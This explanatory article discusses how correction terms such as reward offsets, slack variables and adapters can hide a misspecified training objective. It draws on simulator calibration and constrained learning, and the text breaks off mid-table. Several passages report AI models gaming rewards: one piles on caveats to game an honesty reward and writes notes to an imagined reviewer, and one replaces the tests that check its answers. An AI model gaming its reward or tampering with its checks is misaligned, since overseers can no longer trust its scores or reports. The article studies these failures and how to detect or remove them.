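# How learned correction terms can hide a misspecified training objective

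## What correction terms are and how training runs are judged

A correction term is a fitted quantity that engineers add to a machine-learning model, or to its training objective, to compensate for errors. Engineers commonly use one when they suspect that a hand-written formula is slightly off and want to learn the difference from data, or when a constraint turns out too strict and they want to let the optimiser exceed it a little. But a flexible correction term can also compensate for an error that nobody knew about, so that the metrics people use to judge the training run look good while the error remains.

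### Proxy reward and true reward

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise a score or lower a measure of error. That score or error measure is the training objective. In reinforcement learning, where a model receives numerical rewards for its actions, the objective is to collect as much reward as possible.

Designers rarely have a formula for what they want. A self-driving car should arrive on time, keep its passengers comfortable and obey traffic law, but *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that many such factors are hard to measure and need careful weighing against one another. Designers therefore write down a substitute, or learn one from data, and use it in training. This substitute is called the proxy reward. The true reward is the score that would express what the designers want, and they usually cannot observe it during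 training. Objective misspecification is a difference between what training rewards and what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a proxy misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs as the true reward would, for example by putting the second-best answer first. A proxy that doubled every true score would not be misspecified under this definition, because the ranking would stay the same.

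Laidlaw and colleagues use a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow among human drivers, and the true reward is the negative of total commute time. A designer might well choose average speed as the proxy, because under normal human driving higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Under heavy optimisation, that correlation can fail. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes how vehicles that maximise mean speed could block highway on-ramps, keeping highway traffic fast while leaving people stuck on the ramps.

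This is reward hacking, behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues measure "badly" against a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designers had in mind when they chose the proxy. Under their definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising the proxy must then lead to less true reward than the base policy would have earned. Without the correlation requirement, the definition would also cover a system rewarded for the exact opposite of what its designers wanted, even though that system would not have hacked a reasonable proxy.

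Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview. One reward in that run was meant to encourage honesty, but the model kept gaming it by piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers. The model had also begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned one. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits and changed the training environments.

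Nobody measured a true reward for honesty here, so the formal threshold cannot be used to decide whether the case qualifies. The label rests on Anthropic's judgement that many caveats do not amount to honesty, which seems hard to dispute. Anthropic's account does not mention a correction term, but the case shows the underlying problem of a reward that reinforces behavior its designers did not intend.

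Current models differ widely in how often they game their scoring. The AI safety firm Gray Swan tested leading models on 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time.

### How human judgements become a reward

No one can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of chatbots learn one. They show people a prompt with two responses and record which response each person prefers. They then train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score. The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores to choices:

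P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the responses, r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training lowers the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the formula assigned to the choice people made. With a lead of 2, a pair adds about 0.13 to this loss if people chose the leading response and about 2.13 if they chose the other. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 2 and 0 give the same probability as scores of 102 and 100. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single score is therefore not a probability that the response is correct.

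Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to change behaviour. The model in training, which the field calls the policy, writes responses to many prompts. The reward model scores each response, and an update rule, usually a policy-gradient method, makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the standard version that Wang and colleagues set out, the policy maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

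where y is a response and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the policy as it was before this stage. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. It discourages the policy from straying into kinds of text on which the reward model's scores mean little. Without some restraint of this kind the results can be strange: Laidlaw and colleagues note that optimising a learned reward over a language model's outputs eventually leads to nonsensical responses.

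Some rewards come from an AI judge instead of human raters, and in mathematics and programming a checker or a set of unit tests can do the scoring. These rewards are still proxies. Wang and colleagues observe that a checker that scores only the final answer gives the same mark to a sound derivation and to a correct guess with invented reasoning around it.

### What the headline metrics measure

A training run produces far more text than anyone can read, so engineers follow a few summary numbers, called headline metrics. One is the loss, and another, for reward models, is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. For reinforcement learning, the usual metric is mean reward, the average proxy reward of the policy's outputs.

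These numbers all use the proxy reward, or the human labels behind it, as the standard of comparison, and none uses the true reward. This matters little early in training, when, according to Wang and colleagues, a high proxy reward goes along with real quality. Later, strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the mean reward can keep rising while quality falls.

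An error in the reward can also go months without affecting the usual metrics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often. OpenAI says that this bug "crept in subtly", unlike bugs that show up as a collapsing evaluation score or a spike in a training metric. The company first investigated after users complained about the model's overfamiliar tone, and it found that ChatGPT was writing the word "goblin" 175% more often than before GPT-5.1 came out.

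OpenAI found the cause several months later. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI had trained that personality with a separate reward. When staff compared outputs for the same problem, this reward tended to favour the ones with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit had also spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI does not call this reward hacking, and the term may be too strong because mentioning goblins does little harm. It is still a clear case of objective misspecification, because the reward favoured mentions of goblins that nobody had wanted.

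Similarly, Anthropic says the telltale signs in February were in the model's writing, such as the notes to the reviewer, rather than in a summary metric. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to hack rewards, which the company did not detect until late in training. When Anthropic later froze its training environments for about a month to overhaul them, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

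### A main model plus a correction

Correction terms of very different kinds share one general form:

output = main model + correction

The "output" may be a score, a reward, a limit or the behaviour of a whole network, and the correction may be negative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this form directly, writing the true reward as the proxy reward plus a correction g. This loses no generality, because g can be whatever the proxy got wrong. Wang and colleagues call the same quantity the "proxy gap" and define it as the true reward minus the proxy reward. A perfect correction would equal this gap, but a fitted one comes only as close as the data and the fitting procedure allow. The designers cannot directly check the remaining error, because they would need the true reward.

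Four kinds of correction term matter most here.

- A slack variable is an amount by which a solution may exceed a constraint; the optimiser chooses it during training, usually at a price, so that a limit of 300 words with a slack of 50 becomes in effect a limit of 350.
- A reward offset is an amount added to a reward, either a learned function that adjusts a hand-written formula or a single number that shifts the scores of all responses to one prompt (a prompt offset).
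- A baseline is an estimate of expected reward that the training algorithm subtracts from the reward actually obtained, often just the average over several attempts at the same prompt, and the difference, called the advantage, sets how strongly training reinforces an action.
- An adapter is a small set of new parameters that engineers train on top of a frozen model and can remove afterwards.

Slack variables belong with the other correction terms, even though they loosen a constraint and leave the reward unchanged, because people have to specify constraints too. Laidlaw and colleagues note that constrained reinforcement learning can prevent misbehaviour under a flawed reward, but only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. If a designer gets a constraint wrong, slack can make up for the mistake.

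### Repairing, hiding and collecting an error

A correction of this general form may repair an error or hide it, or engineers may have built it to collect the error so that they can throw it away.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to repair the proxy reward. Their method trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and fits g so that the sum of proxy and correction agrees with those preferences. It then repeats the process with the corrected reward. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this consistently matched or beat the alternatives they tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and it needed far fewer preferences. The preferences were simulated with the Bradley–Terry model, so the result shows that repair is possible when the feedback is sound, and human feedback may be less reliable.

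The hiding case follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose people would rate two responses to one prompt 4 and 3, and two responses to another prompt 2 and 1. A reward model that gives these scores orders both pairs correctly. Adding 5 to both scores for the second prompt makes them 7 and 6. The gaps have not changed, so the loss and the pairwise accuracy stay the same. But an engineer who keeps the two highest-scoring of the four responses, say as training data for another model, now keeps the two worst.

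In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found a milder version of this in real reward models. They trained some models to match the average human rating of the responses to each prompt and left that target out for others. Among the larger models, those without the target had slightly higher pairwise accuracy, 0.761 against 0.753. Yet when the researchers kept the top-scoring 30% of all responses, the selection from these models was worse by 0.118 points on a rating scale from 0 to 4. The difference is small, but anyone choosing by pairwise accuracy would have picked the worse models for this use. An offset shared by all responses to a prompt makes no difference when picking the best of several answers to that prompt, so whether there is an error to hide depends on how people use the scores. The network can learn such an offset even if nobody builds it in, because the loss leaves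 it free to do so.

Collecting unwanted behaviour in a removable part of the model can be a deliberate strategy. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) attached two adapters to a frozen model, one for wanted and one for unwanted behaviour. Whenever an automatic monitor flagged an attempt as reward hacking, only the adapter for unwanted behaviour learned from it. After training, they ablated (switched off) that adapter. In an arithmetic task where the model could cheat by replacing the test that checked its answer, it did so on up to 38% of attempts with both adapters in place. With the adapter for unwanted behaviour removed, the rate of every type of hacking fell almost to zero. A high rate before removal was not a problem in this design, because the adapter was there to absorb the cheating.

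A large correction can therefore be a good or a bad sign, and so can a small one. Anyone who trains or audits a model with a correction term needs a way to tell whether the term is repairing an error, hiding it or collecting it, because a good fit to the data cannot show which. They also need to know whether capping, penalising or removing the term helps by making whatever it has absorbed show up again in the headline metric.

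The evidence on both questions comes from statistics, constrained optimisation, reward modelling, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Researchers in these fields have worked largely separately, studied different problems and measured different things. The general form makes their results easier to compare, but they have not jointly tested it as a theory, and a finding about adapters in an arithmetic task is at best a hint about slack variables.

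## Why a good fit cannot tell a right objective from a corrected wrong one

Statisticians have studied this problem in a simpler setting than machine learning, the calibration of simulators. A simulator is a program that computes how a physical system should behave, and it often needs inputs that nobody can measure. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, give the example of spot welding, in which an electric current melts two sheets of metal together. Engineers can set the current and measure the weld, but they cannot measure the electrical resistance where the sheets touch. The simulator needs that resistance as an input, so engineers adjust its value in the simulator until the simulated welds match the real ones. This process is called calibration, and it resembles training, which also adjusts parameters to fit data.

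### The Kennedy–O'Hagan model

Even with the best possible parameters, a simulator usually differs from reality, because its programmers simplified the physics. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, therefore added a correction term. Slightly simplified, their model of an observation z is

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x stands for the conditions the experimenter controls, such as the current, and η(x, θ) is the simulator's output under those conditions with parameters θ. The discrepancy function δ(x) is the gap between reality and the simulator, and ε is measurement noise. Averaging repeated measurements at the same x reduces the noise but leaves the discrepancy unchanged. In the terms used so far, η is the main model and δ is the correction.

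Kennedy and O'Hagan wanted predictions that included every source of uncertainty and corrected for the error that remained at the best-fitting parameters. They tried the method on data from a release of nuclear radiation at Tomsk. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) still gives a second reason to include the correction term δ: without it, calibration moves the parameters θ away from their true values to compensate for faults elsewhere in the simulator.

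Since nobody knows the shape of δ in advance, Kennedy and O'Hagan describe it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) defines a Gaussian process by the property that the function's values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A covariance function specifies how closely the values at neighbouring points agree, and so how smooth δ is likely to be. The Gaussian process is a prior, an assumption the statistician makes before seeing the data. The usual prior has mean zero, which makes δ as likely to be positive as negative, and it is flexible enough to fit almost any smooth curve.

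### One sum, two unknown parts

That flexibility causes trouble even in a tiny example. Suppose the data follow y = 2x exactly, the main model is θx and the correction is bx. The squared error at each point is then

(2x − θx − bx)² = (2 − θ − b)² x²

which is zero whenever θ + b = 2. The pair θ = 2, b = 0 fits perfectly. So do θ = 1, b = 1 and θ = −5, b = 7. If the right value of θ is 2, the first pair is a right model with nothing to correct and the other two are wrong models with corrections that hide the error. Their losses are identical on every possible dataset of this kind, including any test set that the engineer has held back. The sum θ + b is identifiable, but θ and b are not.

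A Bayesian analysis still gives an estimate of θ, because the priors add information that the data lack. If θ and b have normal priors with mean zero and standard deviations s and t, and the data have established that their sum is 2, then the estimate of θ is 2s²/(s² + t²), with a standard deviation of st/√(s² + t²). Neither formula contains the number of observations. With s = t = 1, the estimate is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.71. With s = 1 and t = 0.1, it is 1.98, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

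The precision of the second result comes entirely from the assumption that b is small, even though the data appear to have determined θ. In *Demonstration of the Relationship between Sensitivity and Identifiability for Inverse Uncertainty Quantification*, Wu, Shirvan and Kozlowski (2018) call this "fake identifiability", where an informative but wrong prior gives a narrow range of estimates far from the truth. They also doubt that good priors are often available, since an engineer who already knew a parameter well would have no reason to calibrate it.

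The example understates the problem because both of its parts are straight lines, so every pair that fits the data perfectly also predicts correctly for any new x. Real corrections seldom have the same shape as the main model, and then how the fit is split between the two also affects predictions.

### The simple machine

*Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) shows this with a simple machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator is βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, and the true efficiency is 0.65. Friction, which the simulator leaves out, reduces the real output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work instead of the 2.6 it would do without friction. The value 0.65 still has a physical meaning as the efficiency at very low effort, where the losses vanish.

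*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) lists the estimates that calibration gives without a discrepancy term, with the uncertainty of each in brackets.

| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
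| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data makes the estimates more certain but does not bring them to the true value of 0.65. With 91 observations between 0.1 and 4, the estimate is off by more than six times its stated uncertainty. The one estimate that comes close, 0.656, does so by luck, and it moves away from the true value as observations are added. The estimates also depend on where the experimenter took the measurements, which should not happen with a physical constant.

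Adding δ helps only partly. O'Hagan reports that the range of plausible values for β becomes much wider and no longer narrows around a wrong value as data accumulate, but it still does not include 0.65.

The reason is the same as in the toy example. Two different pairs of β and δ reproduce the machine exactly between 0 and 4, so no measurement in that range can distinguish them. In the first, β is 0.65 and δ falls steadily from 0 to −0.43. In the second, β is 0.565 and δ rises to about 0.06 before falling to −0.09. A prior centred on zero tends to favour the second pair, because its correction is small and takes both signs, while the first pair's is large and negative. The true discrepancy is like the first pair's, so the prior makes it unlikely.

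Predictions are accurate within the range of the data. At an effort of 1.5, for example, they improve as observations accumulate. At an effort of 6, extra observations do not help, because they all lie between 0 and 4. O'Hagan finds the prediction at 6 still acceptable but says that predictions get worse further out. Far from the data, the Gaussian process returns to its mean of zero, leaving only the simulator βx. At an effort of 20, the real machine does 6.5 units of work, while a simulator with β = 0.565 gives 11.3.

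Using the true efficiency, β = 0.65, with no correction makes this prediction worse, because the simulator then gives 13 at that effort. Extrapolation requires knowing both the right parameter and how the discrepancy continues beyond the data, and O'Hagan calls the second requirement "seriously challenging".

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency when they gave δ a realistic prior. According to O'Hagan, they required δ to be zero and flat at zero effort and to slope downwards at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, as one would expect of friction. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) agrees that this prior works well, but objects that such strong conditions on the slope of an unknown function are hard to obtain. That seems right for most simulators, and engineers who know the shape of an error could often have fixed it.

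### Why more data does not settle it

The simple machine might be an unlucky case. Tuo and Wu give a general result for a simplified version of the Kennedy–O'Hagan method, in which there is no measurement noise, the simulator costs nothing to run, the covariance function of δ is known, and the statistician picks the single most likely θ. Write e(θ) for the list of gaps between reality and the simulator at the data points. The estimate is then the θ that minimises

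e(θ)ᵀ Φ⁻¹ e(θ)

where Φ is the table of covariances that the prior for δ assigns to those points. Without Φ⁻¹, this would be the ordinary sum of squared errors. With it, errors of a shape that the prior makes likely count for little and other errors count for a lot. Under the usual priors, smooth errors are cheap and wiggly ones expensive.

Tuo and Wu prove that as the data points fill the range, the estimate converges to the θ that minimises the limiting form of this quantity. That limiting form still depends on the covariance function, so two statisticians with the same unlimited data but different priors for δ will generally settle on different values of θ. Tuo (2017), in *Adjustments to Computer Models via Projected Kernel Calibration*, concludes that we should regard the original estimate as inconsistent, meaning that it does not approach the right answer as data accumulate.

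A numerical example in Tuo and Wu's paper shows how large the effect can be. They compare three simulators on the interval from −1 to 1. The first two have large, smooth errors, with a typical size of about 3.2. The third has an error of sin(2πx), which oscillates quickly and has a typical size of about 0.7. With 11 evenly spaced data points, the quantity above is 12.6 for the first simulator, 57.9 for the second and 17,979 for the third. The method therefore favours the first simulator, even though the third is closer to reality at every point. It still favoured the first when Tuo and Wu also fitted the smoothness of δ to the data.

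The data do not determine how to divide the fit between the main model and the correction. Fitting the two jointly can even favour a worse main model, if its errors are the kind the correction absorbs easily.

Researchers disagree about which θ is "right" when every θ gives a wrong simulator. Tuo and Wu define it as the value with the smallest average squared error over the range, which is useful because enough data determine it. Tuo later restricted the discrepancy term so that the estimate would reach that value. But for the simple machine, with effort between 0.1 and 4, that value is 0.565, the same as calibration gives without a discrepancy term. A method can therefore be consistent in this sense and never find the physical efficiency. Woody, Ghaffari and Hund (2019), in *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors*, take the pragmatic view that a true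 parameter exists insofar as it helps to predict in settings without data. This second definition seems more useful for a reward, since designers want a reward to remain right when behaviour changes.

### The case for correcting anyway

The Kennedy–O'Hagan method is still useful, because often nobody cares about θ. An engineer predicting a weld's strength at a current between two that the laboratory has already tested needs only the sum of simulator and correction to be right.

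For that purpose the method has a strong guarantee. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) proves that, for noise-free data, the error of the prediction at any point in the range is at most

C × h^v × (size of the simulator's error)

where h is the largest distance from any point in the range to the nearest data point, v describes how smooth the functions are, and C is a constant. If v is 2, halving the gaps between data points cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound covers the worst θ that the statistician allowed, so a badly wrong θ does no lasting harm to predictions inside the range, and in the limit the prior for δ does not matter either. The paper proves a similar convergence result for noisy data.

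Even without a correction term, a model can predict accurately with a wrong parameter value, or predict badly with a nearly correct one. O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools along with it. A simulator fitted to 91 observations between times 0.4 and 4 put the peak temperature at 11.85, close to the real 12.17, although it estimated the initial heating rate at 12.77 when the true value was 10. Fitted only to times between 0.1 and 1, before the peak, the simulator estimated the heating rate at 10.57, which is nearly right, but put the peak above 19.

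However, the guarantee covers only the range of the data. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) fits two calibration methods to data between 0 and 1 and then uses them to predict from −1 to 2. Both fit well between 0 and 1, so comparing their fit to the data could not have shown which would extrapolate better. Outside that range, the method designed to recover the physical parameter stays closer to the true system.

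### From simulators to training runs

The training loss is like the fit between the corrected simulator and the data. If a reward is a hand-written formula plus a learned correction, a low loss shows that the sum is about right on the training distribution, the mix of situations the training data came from, but not that the formula is right. Held-out data from the same mix cannot show this either, just as more observations between 0 and 4 did not reveal the machine's efficiency. A reward model's prompt offset is also unidentified.

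Neural networks rarely have an explicit prior, so the split between θ and the correction b can depend on how they are trained. Suppose we train both parameters in the θ + b = 2 example by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends only on the sum, so its slope is the same for both. If they start at zero and have equal learning rates (the factors that set the size of each step), both end at 1. If the correction's learning rate is ten times as high, training ends at θ = 0.18 and b = 1.82. Both runs reach a loss of zero, but the engineer's choice of learning rates determines how much of the sum comes from the correction.

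This is harmless for many uses, but the split matters once somebody removes the correction, caps it, or reuses the main part elsewhere. The shape of the correction also matters when the distribution shifts, and reinforcement learning shifts it on purpose because it aims to change what the policy does. In the traffic example, a correction fitted to records of ordinary driving contains no information about how much harm a blocked on-ramp causes. A policy that learns to block ramps has left the range of the data, just as the simple machine does at an effort of 20.

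The comparison with simulators is too optimistic, because training reinforces whatever scores well and so pushes a policy towards outputs that score well by mistake. Friction, by contrast, does not depend on what the engineer's simulator predicts, and the machine does not drift towards the efforts at which the prediction is most wrong. Suppose that 1,000 responses are equally good and that their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The scores are right on average, but the highest-scoring response is overrated by about 3.2 on average, and training would reinforce that response most. The convergence theorems above assume that somebody chose the data points without regard to the errors, so they offer no protection against this kind of selection.

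Neural network predictions also come with less warning when they are far from the training data. A Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates grow with distance from the data, although O'Hagan cautions that its intervals may still be too narrow. Collins and colleagues leave neural networks out of their review of simulator approximations, partly because the networks' uncertainty estimates are not yet as reliable in many practical settings. A reward model that outputs a single score provides no uncertainty estimate.

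On the other hand, people who train AI systems can often get new data more easily than nuclear engineers can. According to Wu and colleagues, nuclear engineers usually have to work with old experiments because new ones cost too much. The kind of data matters as well as the amount. In a study of a reactor simulator with five unknown parameters and four measured quantities, Wu and colleagues found that a parameter could become identifiable only if it strongly affected at least one of the quantities used for calibration. In the toy example, a single measurement with the correction switched off would determine θ, while a million more of the original kind would not. Repeated rounds of preference collection, as used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, also help because they extend the data to cover what the current policy does, but only as long as the people giving the judgements can recognise the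 new behaviour as bad.

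## Slack variables in constrained training

Constrained training keeps the designers' requirements separate from the objective. The designers ask the model to do as well as possible on one measure while staying within a limit on another. A company might want a chatbot to be as helpful as possible, provided that it refuses harmful requests. In symbols, the problem is

minimise ℓ₀(θ) subject to ℓ(θ) ≤ ε

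Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ₀ is the main training loss, ℓ is a second loss that measures how far the model falls short of the requirement, and ε is the limit that the designers have chosen. A slack variable u, which cannot be negative, loosens the limit at a cost c(u):

minimise ℓ₀(θ) + c(u) subject to ℓ(θ) ≤ ε + u

This is the relaxed problem, and the optimiser solves it for θ and u together. Slack corrects a limit, whereas Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy function corrects a prediction. In both cases, something other than the data has to determine the size of the correction. The prior did this for simulators, and here the penalty c(u) does it, which the designers at least choose openly.

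### Requirements that conflict

Suppose a designer wants every answer to have at most 100 words and also to contain a 150-word legal notice. No answer can do both, so a solver for the strict problem stops with a message that no solution exists. If the designer instead gives each requirement its own slack variable and penalizes the square of each slack, the solver returns a 125-word answer, consisting of the notice without its last 25 words. This answer breaks both requirements, but the solver no longer reports a conflict. Anyone who checks the two slack values can still detect the conflict, because the values must add up to at least 50 however heavily they are penalized.

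Neural-network training rarely ends with a message that the constraints can't all be met, even without slack. The usual method gives each constraint a multiplier, which is the weight on its violation in the loss. It alternates between adjusting the model to lower the weighted total and updating the multipliers, raising those of constraints the model still violates and lowering those of constraints it meets with room to spare. If two requirements conflict, their multipliers keep growing. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, point out that slack with a quadratic penalty adds a term that shrinks the multipliers, so those of impossible or highly unusual examples no longer grow without limit. This makes training more stable, but it also removes a clear sign that a requirement is impossible.

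Any model satisfies the relaxed constraints if the slack is large enough. Hounie and his co-authors use this fact to prove their results with fewer assumptions. An auditor therefore learns nothing from a report that all constraints are satisfied unless it also gives the slack values.

### What slack costs

A small example shows how the penalty on slack determines how much is used. The problem is to minimise (θ − 3)² subject to θ ≤ 1. The unconstrained minimum is at θ = 3, but the constraint limits θ to 1, where the loss is 4. Slack u relaxes the constraint to θ ≤ 1 + u, so the best choice is θ = 1 + u, which gives a loss of (2 − u)².

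With a penalty of βu² on the slack u, the total (2 − u)² + βu² is smallest at u = 2/(1 + β). With a penalty of γu, the total (2 − u)² + γu is smallest at u = 2 − γ/2, or at u = 0 if γ is 4 or more.

| Cost of slack | Slack | θ |
|---|---|---|
| u² | 1 | 2 |
| 9u² | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 99u² | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 2u | 1 | 2 |
| 3u | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4u or more | 0 | 1 |

Under the quadratic penalty, the slack is never zero, because a very small amount of slack adds almost no penalty and reduces the loss at a rate of 4 per unit. Under the linear penalty, every unit of slack adds the same penalty, so the slack stays at zero if the penalty per unit is high enough. The threshold is 4, the multiplier of the strict problem, which is the rate at which the loss would fall if the limit were loosened slightly. Economists call this rate a shadow price.

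The linear version is the same as an ordinary penalty. The least slack that permits a given θ is max(0, θ − 1), so we can eliminate the slack variable and minimise (θ − 3)² + γ max(0, θ − 1). A penalty is exact if the penalised problem has the same solution as the strict one. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, note that a linear penalty can be exact at a finite weight, while a quadratic one is generally exact only in the limit of infinite weight. They add that deep-learning practitioners largely ignore exactness.

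The threshold also depends on the objective. Suppose a designer mistakenly sets the target at 5 instead of 3. The multiplier of the strict problem rises to 8, and a penalty of 4 per unit, which ruled out slack when the target was 3, now allows a slack of 2. The limit is correct in this case, and the slack absorbs part of an error in the objective. But the slack would also be 2 if 5 were the right target and the limit were too low. Its size shows how strongly the objective and the limit conflict, but not which of them is wrong.

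### Capping a multiplier

One can also solve the strict problem through its multiplier λ. For a fixed λ, (θ − 3)² + λ(θ − 1) is smallest at θ = 3 − λ/2, where it equals 2λ − λ²/4. The right multiplier maximises this minimum value, which gives λ = 4 and θ = 1.

Now suppose an engineer caps λ at 2. The best permitted value is 2, and θ becomes 2. This is the same solution as with slack penalized at 2 per unit, and the total is 3 both ways. The strict method raises the penalty per unit until there are no violations. With a cap, the penalty stops rising at γ, and any violation that reduces the loss by more than γ per unit remains.

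*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie et al., 2026) proves the general version for problems with a separate constraint on every example. Capping all multipliers at γ gives the dual, or multiplier form, of a relaxed problem with a penalty of γ per unit of slack. In convex problems the two forms have the same solution. Training a neural network is generally not a convex problem, so a gap can remain, and the paper bounds it by how flexible the network is. An engineer who clips multipliers only to keep training stable has therefore allowed slack, even though the code contains no slack variable. The engineer can look for it in the constraints whose multipliers have reached the cap.

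A cap on the multipliers first relaxes the constraints with the largest multipliers, which are likely to be constraints on rare examples. Boero and his co-authors show that an example's multiplier equals its influence on the solution divided by its probability in the data, so rare but influential examples have the largest multipliers.

There is still a statistical reason to cap the multipliers. Suppose θ must be as close to 1 as possible without exceeding any possible value of x, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 0, because x can be arbitrarily close to 0, but a training set may contain no values that small, so the learned θ can be too large. If values near 0 are rare enough, this error shrinks only in proportion to 1/log N, where N is the number of examples, so squaring the size of the dataset only halves the error. With capped multipliers, the error bound no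 longer depends on such rare points, and a lower cap gives a tighter bound.

Boero and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a team of AI agents would solve a given programming problem. The data came from two collections, one of which, HumanEval, contributed far fewer examples. They limited the loss on every example and capped the multipliers at 1, which allowed some slack in the constraints. Even with this slack, accuracy on HumanEval was 10.0% higher than under ordinary training, while accuracy on the larger collection was 0.7% lower.

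### The case for a limit that can move

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon introduced *Resilient Constrained Learning* in 2023, for constraints on averages. "Resilient" here means robust to misspecified requirements. Designers often have to guess a limit, and some training examples have wrong labels. Strict enforcement then distorts the whole model to satisfy a mistake. A resilient method loosens each limit until a little more slack would raise the cost as much as it lowers the loss. In the example with cost u², this happens at u = 1, where the loss falls and the cost rises at the same rate of 2.

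Boero and his co-authors illustrate the benefit by fitting a curve to noisy points from a sine wave. The curve had to pass within a fixed distance of every point while wiggling as little as possible. Under strict constraints, it followed the noise. Capping the multipliers at 1.3 relaxed the constraints at a small fraction of the points, which produced a smoother curve that matched new data better. The slack corrected the mistake of requiring the curve to pass so close to those points.

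However, the method finds constraints that conflict with the objective, and these are not necessarily wrong. A noisy point conflicts with it because the curve has to bend to fit the point. A sound safety requirement also conflicts with it whenever the objective rewards unsafe behaviour, which is when the designers need the requirement most. The defence works for errors that look like noise, scattered over a few examples that the rest of the data contradicts. It is much weaker when the objective itself is wrong, because the requirement may then be the only part of the problem that still reflects what the designers want.

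### How an average hides its worst cases

Many methods impose a requirement only on average. Suppose a model's constraint loss must be at or below zero, and the loss is −0.1 on 90 samples and +0.8 on another 10. The average is (−9 + 8)/100 = −0.01, so the model passes, although it badly violates the requirement on one sample in ten.

An average constraint is equivalent to giving each sample its own slack without penalty, provided the slack values, which can now be negative, average zero or less. Good behaviour on easy samples then offsets bad behaviour on hard ones. The problem gets worse with several requirements, since Boero and his co-authors observe that a model can meet all of them on average while no group of inputs meets all of them at once. In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of safe reinforcement learning, where most methods limit only the expected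 total of violations. They consider this insufficient where a single violation is unacceptable.

### One constraint for each training example

Hounie and colleagues replaced the average with a separate constraint and multiplier for each training example. They tested this on three fine-tuning tasks with small models.

In the first experiment, which concerned safety, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters had to stay close to a helpful but unsafe reference model on ordinary instructions. Constraints required it to have a high probability of refusing each harmful prompt and a low probability of refusing each ordinary one. The researchers kept only training data that all human raters had rated the same way for safety.

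In the tool-calling task, models with about 1 billion parameters could call a tool, ask a follow-up question, tell the user that the available tools cannot do the job, or answer directly, which counted as a hallucination. The constraints set a minimum probability for the right choice and a maximum for wrong ones.

In the third task, a model ranked ten search passages. The objective favoured short passages, and the constraints required the correct passage to outscore each of the other nine by a margin.

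The researchers compared separate constraints with a single average constraint and with a fixed-weight penalty. The table shows the average constraint loss over the worst 5% of test examples.

| Method | Safety | Tool calling | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
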